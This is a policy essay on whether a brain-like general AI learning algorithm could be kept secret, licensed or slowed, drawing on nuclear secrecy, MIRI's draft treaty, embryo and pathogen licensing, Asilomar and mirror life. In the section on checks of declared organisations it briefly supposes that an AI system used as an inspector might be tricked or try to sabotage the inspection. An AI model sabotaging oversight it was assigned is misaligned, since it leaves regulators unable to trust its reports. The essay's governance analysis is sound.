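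Laboratories already vary what they publish according to the danger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, because neither attack affected systems in production. In November the company shared findings on another family of encryption methods privately before publishing them. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) uses the episode as a case study in why responsible communication can mean waiting. The danger of a new learning algorithm would be harder to judge. A cryptographer can usually tell which systems an attack would break, but the first version of a brain-like algorithm might look like another modest result until someone improved it.

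The December case also gives a rough idea of how soon others might catch up. Both companies made their discoveries while testing general-purpose models, so a rival with an equally strong model might make the same discoveries by asking it. One of the Reuters sources noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause.

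### Why a bomb design is easier to protect

Nuclear secrecy worked partly because knowing how to build a bomb was never enough to build one. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Building it would have required plutonium or enriched uranium, which take large industrial plants to make. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and chemical plants to produce the plutonium, and they did not test a close copy until August 1949.

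If a learning algorithm ran on ordinary hardware, a thief could start using it immediately. The algorithm could also be very short. nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines a GPT-style language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more. A leading laboratory's full recipe is much longer and includes many details of data and tuning, so someone who copied only the core idea might struggle for a while. But Byrnes expects a brain-like system to need very little research between the first impressive version and superintelligence, so he would not expect those missing details to delay people for long.

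Rediscovery is the larger problem, because better security doesn't prevent it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Many universities and start-ups could repeat work on that scale. Scher also cautions that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. That would slow down a small group trying to rediscover a better way of training language models, but it would be much less of an obstacle to rediscovering an algorithm that is dangerous because it works on a small computer.

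Keeping research secret can reveal that it exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Announcing a result gives an even clearer hint. Cryptographers have known since December 2026 that AI can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, which gives them a reason to look for such weaknesses. A laboratory that demonstrated general AI on a small computer would show competitors that such an algorithm exists, even if it did not explain how the algorithm worked.

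### Leaks through people

Someone who understands an algorithm can take it to another organization without copying a file. According to Situational Awareness, a short conversation could convey many of the key secrets in AI, and thousands of people had access to the most important ones in 2024, with almost no background checks. Staff also change jobs often, and California, where several of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

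Aschenbrenner still thought the secrets were defensible, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one breakthrough. The essay's best example is quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell securities. Some employees told Aschenbrenner that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their edge. This shows that money, contracts and a habit of discretion can protect valuable ideas for a time. But a trading firm can survive an occasional leak by developing a new strategy, while a single public leak of an algorithm that anyone can use at home would end its secrecy.

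A government could impose stricter protection. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The highest is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services and would involve isolated computers, guarded buildings and intensive vetting. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says that only small groups would have to accept the harshest conditions, since most employees at an AI laboratory don't need direct access to the full model weights. These measures would protect an algorithm less well than weights, because weights are too large to memorise, while the people who invent and improve an algorithm have to understand it.

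Vetting would also shrink the workforce. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many might not pass a US background check. Reuters heard a similar worry about the NSA's plans, that the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Engineers who left would take what they knew with them, and Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work for a start-up instead.

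### Leaks through a model's outputs

A company that keeps its staff and computers secure still has to let customers use its model if it wants to sell it. A competitor can then distil the model by training another on its answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

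Someone who copies a model's abilities through distillation may not need the method that produced them. OpenAI kept the training method for its reasoning model o1 secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months after o1's first release, DeepSeek published R1, a model with similar abilities, and explained how it was trained. OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had distilled o1. Whether DeepSeek copied o1, rediscovered the method or did both, OpenAI's secret lost most of its value within months.

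Distillation might be less useful for copying brain-like AGI. A student model could learn to imitate what the system had already said and done, but it probably would not learn new subjects the way the original does. The greater risk would be theft of a working copy. Someone who steals today's model weights does not get the training method with them, but a system that kept learning while in use would have to include its learning algorithm, so a single stolen copy could reveal both. Its owner would do best to keep the software on guarded servers and sell customers only its answers. Even so, Nevo says there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets.

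### What a delay is worth

The legal tools mostly act on knowledge that already exists. They can slow its spread from one group to others, but they leave everyone else free to look for it. How long the secret lasts depends on how many people are looking. Suppose one group has found an algorithm and hidden it, and 20 others are searching for it, each with a 5% chance of finding it in any year. The chance that they all fail is 36% (0.95^20) in the first year and 13% over two years. With only five groups at 2% each, the secret would have a 36% chance of lasting ten years. These figures are illustrative and assume that the groups' chances are independent. In reality, a hint would help all of them at once, as would AI systems that can do research.

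Short delays can matter. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the measurement. German physicists got a discouraging result for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, but withholding a single measurement may have made a difference.

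Several months would be enough to test a new AI system more carefully, warn other governments and repair the most exposed computer systems. One or two years might allow some safety research and the start of an international agreement. Situational Awareness similarly argues that a lead of one to two years over rival countries would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate is for today's expensive methods. A new algorithm could give its discoverer a longer lead, or a much shorter one if the remaining ideas were already in the open literature.

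The delay from keeping an algorithm secret is useful only if people use the time to prepare. Replacing vulnerable encryption systems is a clear task with a rough completion date, but nobody knows how long the safety work for general AI would take. Secrecy would also make that work harder, because fewer outside researchers could examine the algorithm and regulators might not know it existed. Whoever found the algorithm first could still use it to build a dangerous system without revealing it.

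Secrecy helps most when the discoverer recognises the danger early, tells very few people and does not build the system. No US law requires a private laboratory to do any of this for a learning algorithm. Even a born-secret rule would apply only once someone had the idea. To prevent the discovery, a government would have to restrict research before anyone knew which line of work would lead to it.

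## Could research into learning algorithms be licensed?

Licensing would make it an offence to start research into learning algorithms without permission, whereas scientists can normally study anything the law doesn't forbid. Britain has regulated research on human embryos this way since the early 1990s, and the United States has similar rules for the most dangerous pathogens. Licensing would probably restrain companies and universities that mean to obey the law. It would work much less well on early research towards brain-like AGI, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary neuroscience and leaves little for an inspector to find.

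### What the law would have to contain

A licensing law has to define the activity that needs a licence, name an authority to grant it, set conditions, provide for inspections and punish unlicensed work. For AI, the most developed text is MIRI's draft treaty, in which Scher and colleagues define the research in Article VIII and cover enforcement in Article IX.

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

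- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training on scattered computers, or of evading the treaty's compute thresholds
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains legal if it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

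A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue, but national governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Countries would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Article VIII leaves the division to decide which class each of the four kinds of restricted research belongs in. The division could also change the definitions later.

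Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, impose penalties and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside selected organisations. Researchers could ask whether a project was restricted, but the draft has no procedure for applying to do controlled research. A national law would have to settle who could apply, what they would have to show and how quickly they would get an answer.

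The definition covers "other artificial intelligence paradigms" as well as machine learning. Only the notes to the article mention brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of connections between neurons), as fields the treaty could restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The treaty would therefore not automatically restrict the research that most worries Byrnes.

### Three projects under Article VIII

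Suppose a start-up invents a training method that brings a language model to a given test score with a tenth of the usual compute. Article VIII clearly restricts this. Smaller gains are harder to classify. Few people would call a 10% saving dramatic, but 22 such savings in a row cut the compute by a factor of ten. The start-up also could not know how much its method saved until it had run the experiments, and by then it might have broken the law. Requiring a licence for any attempt to improve training would be clearer but would cover far more projects.

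Suppose a hospital team builds a system that learns to recognise a rare tumour from fifty scans instead of thousands. If the team adapts a known method and adds some knowledge of anatomy, the exemption for medical diagnosis applies. If the saving comes from a new learning rule that would work equally well on text, the project also improves general training methods. Scher and colleagues treat the fact that people need much less data than machines as a sign that better algorithms exist. Because the exemption depends on what the software is for and the restriction depends on what else the method could do, an inspector would have to understand the code to tell which one applied.

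The hardest case is a university laboratory that simulates a small patch of mouse visual cortex on two graphics cards. It is testing a theory of how the layers of the cortex learn to predict what the animal will see next, and it publishes everything. None of the four listed kinds clearly fits, because the laboratory is not training a general-purpose AI, and neither does the exemption for applications, because this is basic science. The general clause would apply if the theory were right and led towards superintelligence, but nobody could judge that beforehand. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes dozens of conflicting theories of the cortical layers, some supported by unimpressive toy simulations. A regulator would have little reason to single out this laboratory's theory, yet if Byrnes is right about the cortex, the project could be the most dangerous of the three.

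A treaty could restrict every simulation of the cortex that includes learning. Researchers would at least know which work was restricted, but the rule would also cover work on memory, vision and epilepsy. It would still miss someone who found the same algorithm without studying the brain.

### Embryo research

In Britain it is a crime to create or use a human embryo in a laboratory without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. A research licence lasts up to three years. The applicant must show that the work serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding infertility or miscarriage, and that it requires the use of embryos. Inspectors visit licensed laboratories. No licence can allow research on an embryo more than 14 days old. Working without a licence is punishable by up to two years in prison, and breaking the 14-day limit by up to ten.

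The delay from licensing seems bearable. When the biologist Kathy Niakan applied in 2015 to edit the genes of embryos, then a controversial request, approval took about five months. No British researcher is known to have faced prosecution for breaking the 14-day limit. For its first 25 years, though, the limit was easy to obey because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped, although no American law required the New York team to stop.

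New techniques have still raised doubts about what the definition covers. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but cloning does not involve fertilisation. In 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. Scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells. These largely fall outside the Act, so British researchers drew up a voluntary code for them in 2024. A learning algorithm would be harder to define than an embryo, and AI techniques change faster.

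### Dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program controls several dozen pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register before keeping any of them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit the laboratories, and possessing a listed agent without registration can lead to five years in prison. The programme covers between 200 and 300 organisations.

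Licensing of US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens has a mixed record. Texas A&M University failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis in 2006. A campaign group found out through a public-records request, and the university later paid $1 million. In 2015 a private company discovered live anthrax in a shipment from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. For about a decade, Dugway had been sending out spores it believed were dead, and almost 200 laboratories had received them. Dugway was registered, but its licence had not prevented the mistake. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox on the National Institutes of Health campus, in a storeroom that inspectors had not known to check.

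Beatrice Dias and colleagues measured the burden in 2010 by comparing anthrax and Ebola research before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers and researchers grew, but the number of papers published per million dollars of funding fell by a factor of two to five. Some of that drop may have come from the surge in funding after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

Gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily, is a closer parallel to AI because the American rules depend on what an experiment is expected to produce. In 2014 the government stopped funding some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause also stopped scientists from trying to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that they could test treatments. Officials later exempted some projects. From the end of 2017, a government panel instead reviewed projects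 that could be "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Only a handful reached the panel in the next five years. Congress's auditors concluded in 2023 that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" was too vague.

It can be hard to judge in advance which experiments need review. NIH decided that a project it funded in Wuhan did not need the panel's review, but in one experiment, mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in 2021 that the result was unexpected. The review also applied only to federally funded research. In May 2025 President Trump paused funding again and ordered a new policy.

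Article VIII would require the same kind of prediction about learning algorithms. A virologist at least starts with a known virus and can compare it with others, but the laboratory simulating mouse cortex has nothing similar to compare its theory with. Private funders also pay for a much larger share of AI research than of virology.

### Whether the United States already licenses frontier models

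In 2026 the US government began deciding when some AI companies could release their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these decisions together as equivalent to a licensing regime. Official and company documents support a narrower claim, that the government approved particular releases but did not generally require developers to seek a licence.

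The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says the order stops short of formal licensing.

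Ten days later the government used export law instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Secretary wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

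OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes the limit to a government request and says only that the company told officials about its partners' participation. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participation of about 20 companies. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

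Anthropic was under a binding legal restriction for 18 days, so the government's approval mattered, whatever officials called it. Other developers had reason to fear similar treatment. But no law required them to apply for permission, and they had no public standards to meet. The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

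None of this licenses research. Officials intervened over finished models from well-known companies, and the planned review would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Even the statutory power that Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Quartz, 2026). A general AI trained with modest compute would not reach that threshold.

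### How much hardware an inspector could look for

Scher cites *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by Peter Barnett, who also wrote *The Closing Window*. Barnett identified 36 pre-training innovations used in the two models and estimated the hardware and total compute used to develop each one. Half needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, and research on that scale would be very hard to inspect.

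Eight H100s fit in one standard server and, at 40% of their peak speed, could perform 10^21 operations in about four days. Under MIRI's draft, that server would be half the size of the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities, and 10^21 operations would be a tenth of the compute at which training needs approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, so inspectors enforcing a research licence would have to rely mostly on people, code and documents.

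The other half of the innovations needed more hardware, and some of those projects would be easier to notice. Barnett found that among innovations requiring substantial resources, the amount required doubled each year. But all 36 innovations concerned training large language models, and someone testing a brain-like algorithm designed for a small computer might need less hardware.

### Checks on declared organisations

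Scher's catalogue lists 28 measures for enforcing research restrictions. Eight are meant to find or deter covert projects, for example through whistleblowers and intelligence work. Five check what monitored chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous algorithms, data and AI systems from spreading. The other 12 would apply to organisations, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that had declared themselves to inspectors because their legal work was close to restricted research. Scher leaves open which research to restrict, so all the measures assume that governments have agreed on a definition.

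A declared organisation would register its research plans in advance. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because a researcher who broke the rules would have either avoided registration or been approved by an inspector by mistake. Hospitals and universities already submit experiments on people to ethics boards before starting them. Software could speed up the process for AI research, but it would not make an experiment's effects easier to predict.

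During the work, an AI system would read the organisation's code, experiment logs and documents for signs of restricted research. For example, it could tell inspectors only that a program contained a new training algorithm, without showing them the organisation's secrets. Scher considers automated checks the best way to monitor declared organisations. Inspectors would still need proof that the organisation had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. The system might also be incompetent or try to sabotage the inspection.

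Full-time auditors could also work on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers would submit their results for another check before publication, which would mean changing the common practice of developing code in public repositories. Groups of five or more employees from different divisions could also regularly sign statements that they knew of no restricted research. The statements would cost little, but Scher doubts they would stop a highly competent violator.

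Inspectors who can't recognise a new algorithm could still look for prohibited research by testing whether an organisation's models are improving. If a treaty has frozen both compute and research, the models should not keep getting better, so an unexplained improvement would justify an investigation. However, testers need access to the models, and current tests can't measure a model's abilities precisely.

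Most of these measures suit a large company with managers, records and a business to lose. A three-person neuroscience laboratory could manage to register a project, but giving it a resident auditor would make little sense. Inspectors could also review training on monitored clusters to stop a covert project from using them to scale up a new method. That would help if the method still needed a large cluster, but not if it worked on a gaming computer.

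### Whether researchers would obey

Byrnes thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate this research. In his view, progress towards a new kind of AI depends on people who experiment with toy models and post their papers on arXiv and their code on GitHub. He calls regulating them "a hell of an ask" and considers discussing it a waste of time, even if regulation were a good idea. He also expects regulators to misjudge the work. Many of these researchers say it will make AI more controllable, robust or interpretable, and Byrnes thinks they are sincere but mistaken. An honest licence application could therefore make a dangerous project sound like safety research.

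The politics so far support Byrnes. The US government disclaimed mandatory licensing even for finished models with serious hacking abilities, and licensing small experiments would be a much bigger step. But his argument leaves open how well a ban would work if a frightening demonstration made one politically possible.

Scher, who is not responding to Byrnes, is more hopeful about the effect of a ban. He expects that if governments made restricted research a crime, many researchers would stop for fear of punishment or stigma, and investors would withdraw. He informally estimates that work on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

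A cut that large could delay the discovery of an algorithm for a long time. In the earlier illustration of 20 groups searching for one, the chance that all of them failed was 36% after one year. With a tenth of the effort, the chance would take ten years to fall that far. With a hundredth, there would still be a 90% chance after ten years that nobody had found it.

The reduction might be smaller for brain-like AGI. Scher's estimate covers frontier AI research, which depends heavily on salaries, investors and hardware. A few academics with a server need much less, and if the law did not clearly cover their simulation, they would have no reason to stop. Researchers in countries outside the treaty could also continue. Deterrence would weaken further as AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because a covert project would then need computers but not human experts.

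## Can brain-inspired AI research be slowed or steered beforehand?

Funders, journals and scientists can change the course of research without a new law by refusing to pay for a line of work, holding back results or agreeing among themselves to stop. They can also speed up work that would make a dangerous technology safer, so that the safeguards arrive before the technology does. This strategy is called differential technology development. Byrnes proposes a version for brain-like AGI, in which neuroscientists would work out where human motives come from before they work out how the cortex learns. Most of the field works in the opposite order, and in 2026 one company raised $500 million to look for the learning algorithm.

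### Learning and steering in the brain

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts life knowing very little and learns from experience, much like a neural network whose weights are still random. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that evolution has largely fixed. It produces the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

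The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas they did not evolve to recognize. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels shame, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Babies laugh when someone tickles them, perhaps because innate circuits detect a hint of danger in a safe setting. An assessor for laughter would begin with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem and keep only those that helped it predict laughter, so that years later it could respond to a joke.

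Some of the evidence fits the theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect special-purpose circuits to have evolved. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) interprets the same pattern as a division between learning and steering. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might need many cell types anyway, and Asterisk's essay describes the theory's details as far from validated.

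### Studying the motives first

A learning algorithm pursues whatever its reward signals favour. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes would like researchers to understand the brain's steering circuits a very long time before they understand the cortex, because developers would then have one worked example of how a powerful learner comes to care about others. Byrnes argues that if researchers understand the cortex first, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of general AI without knowing how to make them compassionate, even if they want to.

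He thinks the field is heading the wrong way. He says almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem, and that the cortex is also the easier problem because its structure is repetitive. The neuroscientist Ann Kennedy, who moved into the areas below the cortex, said in *Theory Beneath the Cortical Surface*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, that she found a lot of opportunity there for a theorist. Public funders have favoured the cortex too. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, spent about $100 million on MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in the hope of improving machine learning.

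Byrnes supports connectomics because he expects wiring maps to help researchers understand the brain's motives more than how it learns. In the cortex, a map mostly records what the animal has already learned, like a file of trained weights, and gives only indirect evidence of the learning rule. In the hypothalamus, the wiring is much closer to the innate program.

Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* proposes that the US government spend $150 million over five years on complete maps of five brains: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so comparing them might show which circuits produce which social instincts. Marblestone and Payne say a map that was once expected to cost $1 billion could soon cost about $30 million, and they schedule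 the first complete mouse map for the end of the second year. In 2023, a software engineer at the Princeton laboratory that mapped the fruit fly's brain commented on Byrnes's essay that a mouse map within a decade was somewhat optimistic, mainly because people still had to proofread the results. Imaging has improved since then, but Payne runs an organisation that develops these methods and has an interest in the faster estimate.

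The plan could also speed up the discovery it is meant to prepare for. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that long before anyone can copy a person's entire brain into a computer, researchers will be able to emulate useful parts of it, and AI developers will build on those parts. The essay's author believes only "a little bit" that connectomics is an exception. Marblestone and Payne give some grounds for the worry, since they also promise wiring templates for more efficient chips and students trained in brain-inspired AI engineering. Their maps would also include the cortex.

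Even if the plan worked perfectly, it would help only developers who chose to use the results. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could eventually train general AI, some of them would leave the compassion out, through carelessness or to save time.

### Who is paying for brain-inspired AI

Flourish, the American start-up that raised the $500 million, was valued at $2.5 billion in June 2026. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, and the other investors include Alphabet's venture arm GV, Lux Capital and the healthcare fund Catalio, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Flourish wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and build AI that learns continuously on a tiny fraction of today's compute, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*. That is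 very close to the discovery Byrnes fears, and the funding round is more than three times the cost of the five brain maps.

Other Western companies are smaller or less focused on the brain. Stanhope AI in London raised $8 million for brain-inspired systems that adapt to the physical world, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Funding supports development of adaptive artificial intelligence for the physical world*. Yann LeCun, whose proposed route to general AI overlaps with Byrnes's picture of the brain, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company.

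In China, brain-inspired AI has been state policy since at least 2017, when a national plan named it alongside conventional machine learning and brain-computer interfaces. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described work at about 30 organisations across the three fields. In 2025, Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, a computer that simulates about two billion neurons, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, a language model whose units fire in bursts somewhat like neurons. SpikingBrain was adapted from an existing language model, so it is not really the new learning algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

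The label "brain-inspired" is used loosely. Hannas and colleagues found that Chinese programmes apply it to everything from exact mathematical models of brain processes to any attempt at artificial intelligence, on the grounds that intelligence first came from brains. A funder who refused all work with that label would block a lot of harmless research and could still pay for the dangerous algorithm under another name.

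Large ventures like Flourish depend on a few investors, and persuading one of them not to fund the work could remove a lot of money. But a laboratory simulating a patch of cortex on two graphics cards can continue without funding from an investor like Jeff Bezos.

### Holding back results

Scientists could also agree not to publish theories of how the cortex learns. Byrnes tries to say as little as he can about the details. But in *Foom & Doom 1* he expects that once somebody understands in outline how the brain learns, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help fill in the rest. The agreement would therefore have to cover the few papers that contain the outline, and their authors would have to recognise what they had found.

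The best-known experiment with such a norm in AI lasted nine months. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Two graduate students released their own replica in August, and OpenAI published the full model in November. OpenAI could at least test the system it had built. A neuroscientist deciding whether to withhold an unproven theory would have much less evidence of the risk, and would be giving up a paper on which a job might depend.

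### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists have stopped their own work before. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses.

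About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Despite a few objections, including James Watson's, they agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to postpone the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

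The full pause had lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. Scientists gave up little, since most could soon do the experiments they had postponed. The US National Institutes of Health turned the conclusions into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Competition put some strain on the rules. In 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results.

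Asilomar had several advantages that AI lacks. Few laboratories could do the experiments, one public agency funded much of the American work, and researchers could expect to resume their work soon. Weakened bacteria also provided a technical way to reduce the risk. The closest equivalent for general AI would be a sealed test environment, which Byrnes lists as something still to be designed.

A later attempt at restraint in genetics failed because of one scientist. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Three years later, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, so the norm partly recovered. But once a learning algorithm had been published,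 punishing its inventor would not stop others from using it.

### Mirror life

The most encouraging recent case involves mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules of life could have either of two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It might evade immune systems and the viruses and microbes that normally prey on bacteria, so it could spread through people, livestock and crops.

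In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* says the international scientific community then took up the warning. Some of the 38 had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had received American public funding for such a project and gave it up. The EU and China had also funded work towards mirror life, with some projects as recent as 2019. According to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), no research group was known to be trying to create it by July 2026.

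Scientists have refrained from making mirror bacteria for two years, but nobody could have made one in that time anyway. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that it will become possible in 10 to 30 years. Meanwhile, scientists continue to make many of the parts. Mirror proteins are promising as drugs because they last longer in the body, and other laboratories are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. Someone could eventually combine the two lines of work to build a mirror cell. The UN's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that mirror enzymes able to copy mirror genetic material already exist, and that further progress could allow more people to attempt a whole organism. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists therefore want a ban or heavy restrictions.

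Mirror life shows that researchers will sometimes abandon a goal decades before they could reach it, including people who had built a project around it. But this goal was unusually easy to give up, because most of the medical value lies in mirror molecules and very little in a living mirror cell. General AI is itself what companies hope to profit from. Biologists could also draw a line at an organism that reproduces, whereas nobody knows where to draw one between a toy model of the cortex and the algorithm that would make general AI possible. Finally, experts agree on the danger of mirror bacteria, while many AI researchers consider Byrnes's scenario far-fetched.

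### The costs of slowing down

The most obvious drawback of a general slowdown in brain research is that it would delay medical work on brain disorders. Marblestone and Payne say that autism, schizophrenia and major depression increasingly look like disorders of wiring, in which the brain's anatomy is intact but its long-range connections differ slightly. Jain and Lichtman (2026) hope that AI will find the characteristic patterns, or "fingerprints", of such diseases in wiring maps.

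Byrnes's version would sacrifice fewer benefits, because he wants the maps made and more research on the hypothalamus, which obesity drugs already target. The main loss would be slower progress in understanding how the cortex learns, which matters for basic science and perhaps for recovery after a stroke. Nobody has a theory of how the cortex learns, so it is difficult to estimate what treatments might come from one.

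Another objection is that cautious researchers who stopped would leave the discovery to others. China's 2017 plan aims for a "first mover advantage", and Flourish's investors are unlikely to wait. In the earlier illustration, 20 groups each have a 5% chance of finding the algorithm in a year. If the five most careful groups stopped, the chance that nobody found it in the first year would rise from 36% to 46%, and the average wait would grow by about four months. But the chance that a careful group found it first would fall from one in four to zero. On these numbers, a partial moratorium does more harm than good, unless the careful groups would have published the algorithm anyway, since their finding it first would then have little benefit.

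### Whether an early discovery would be safer

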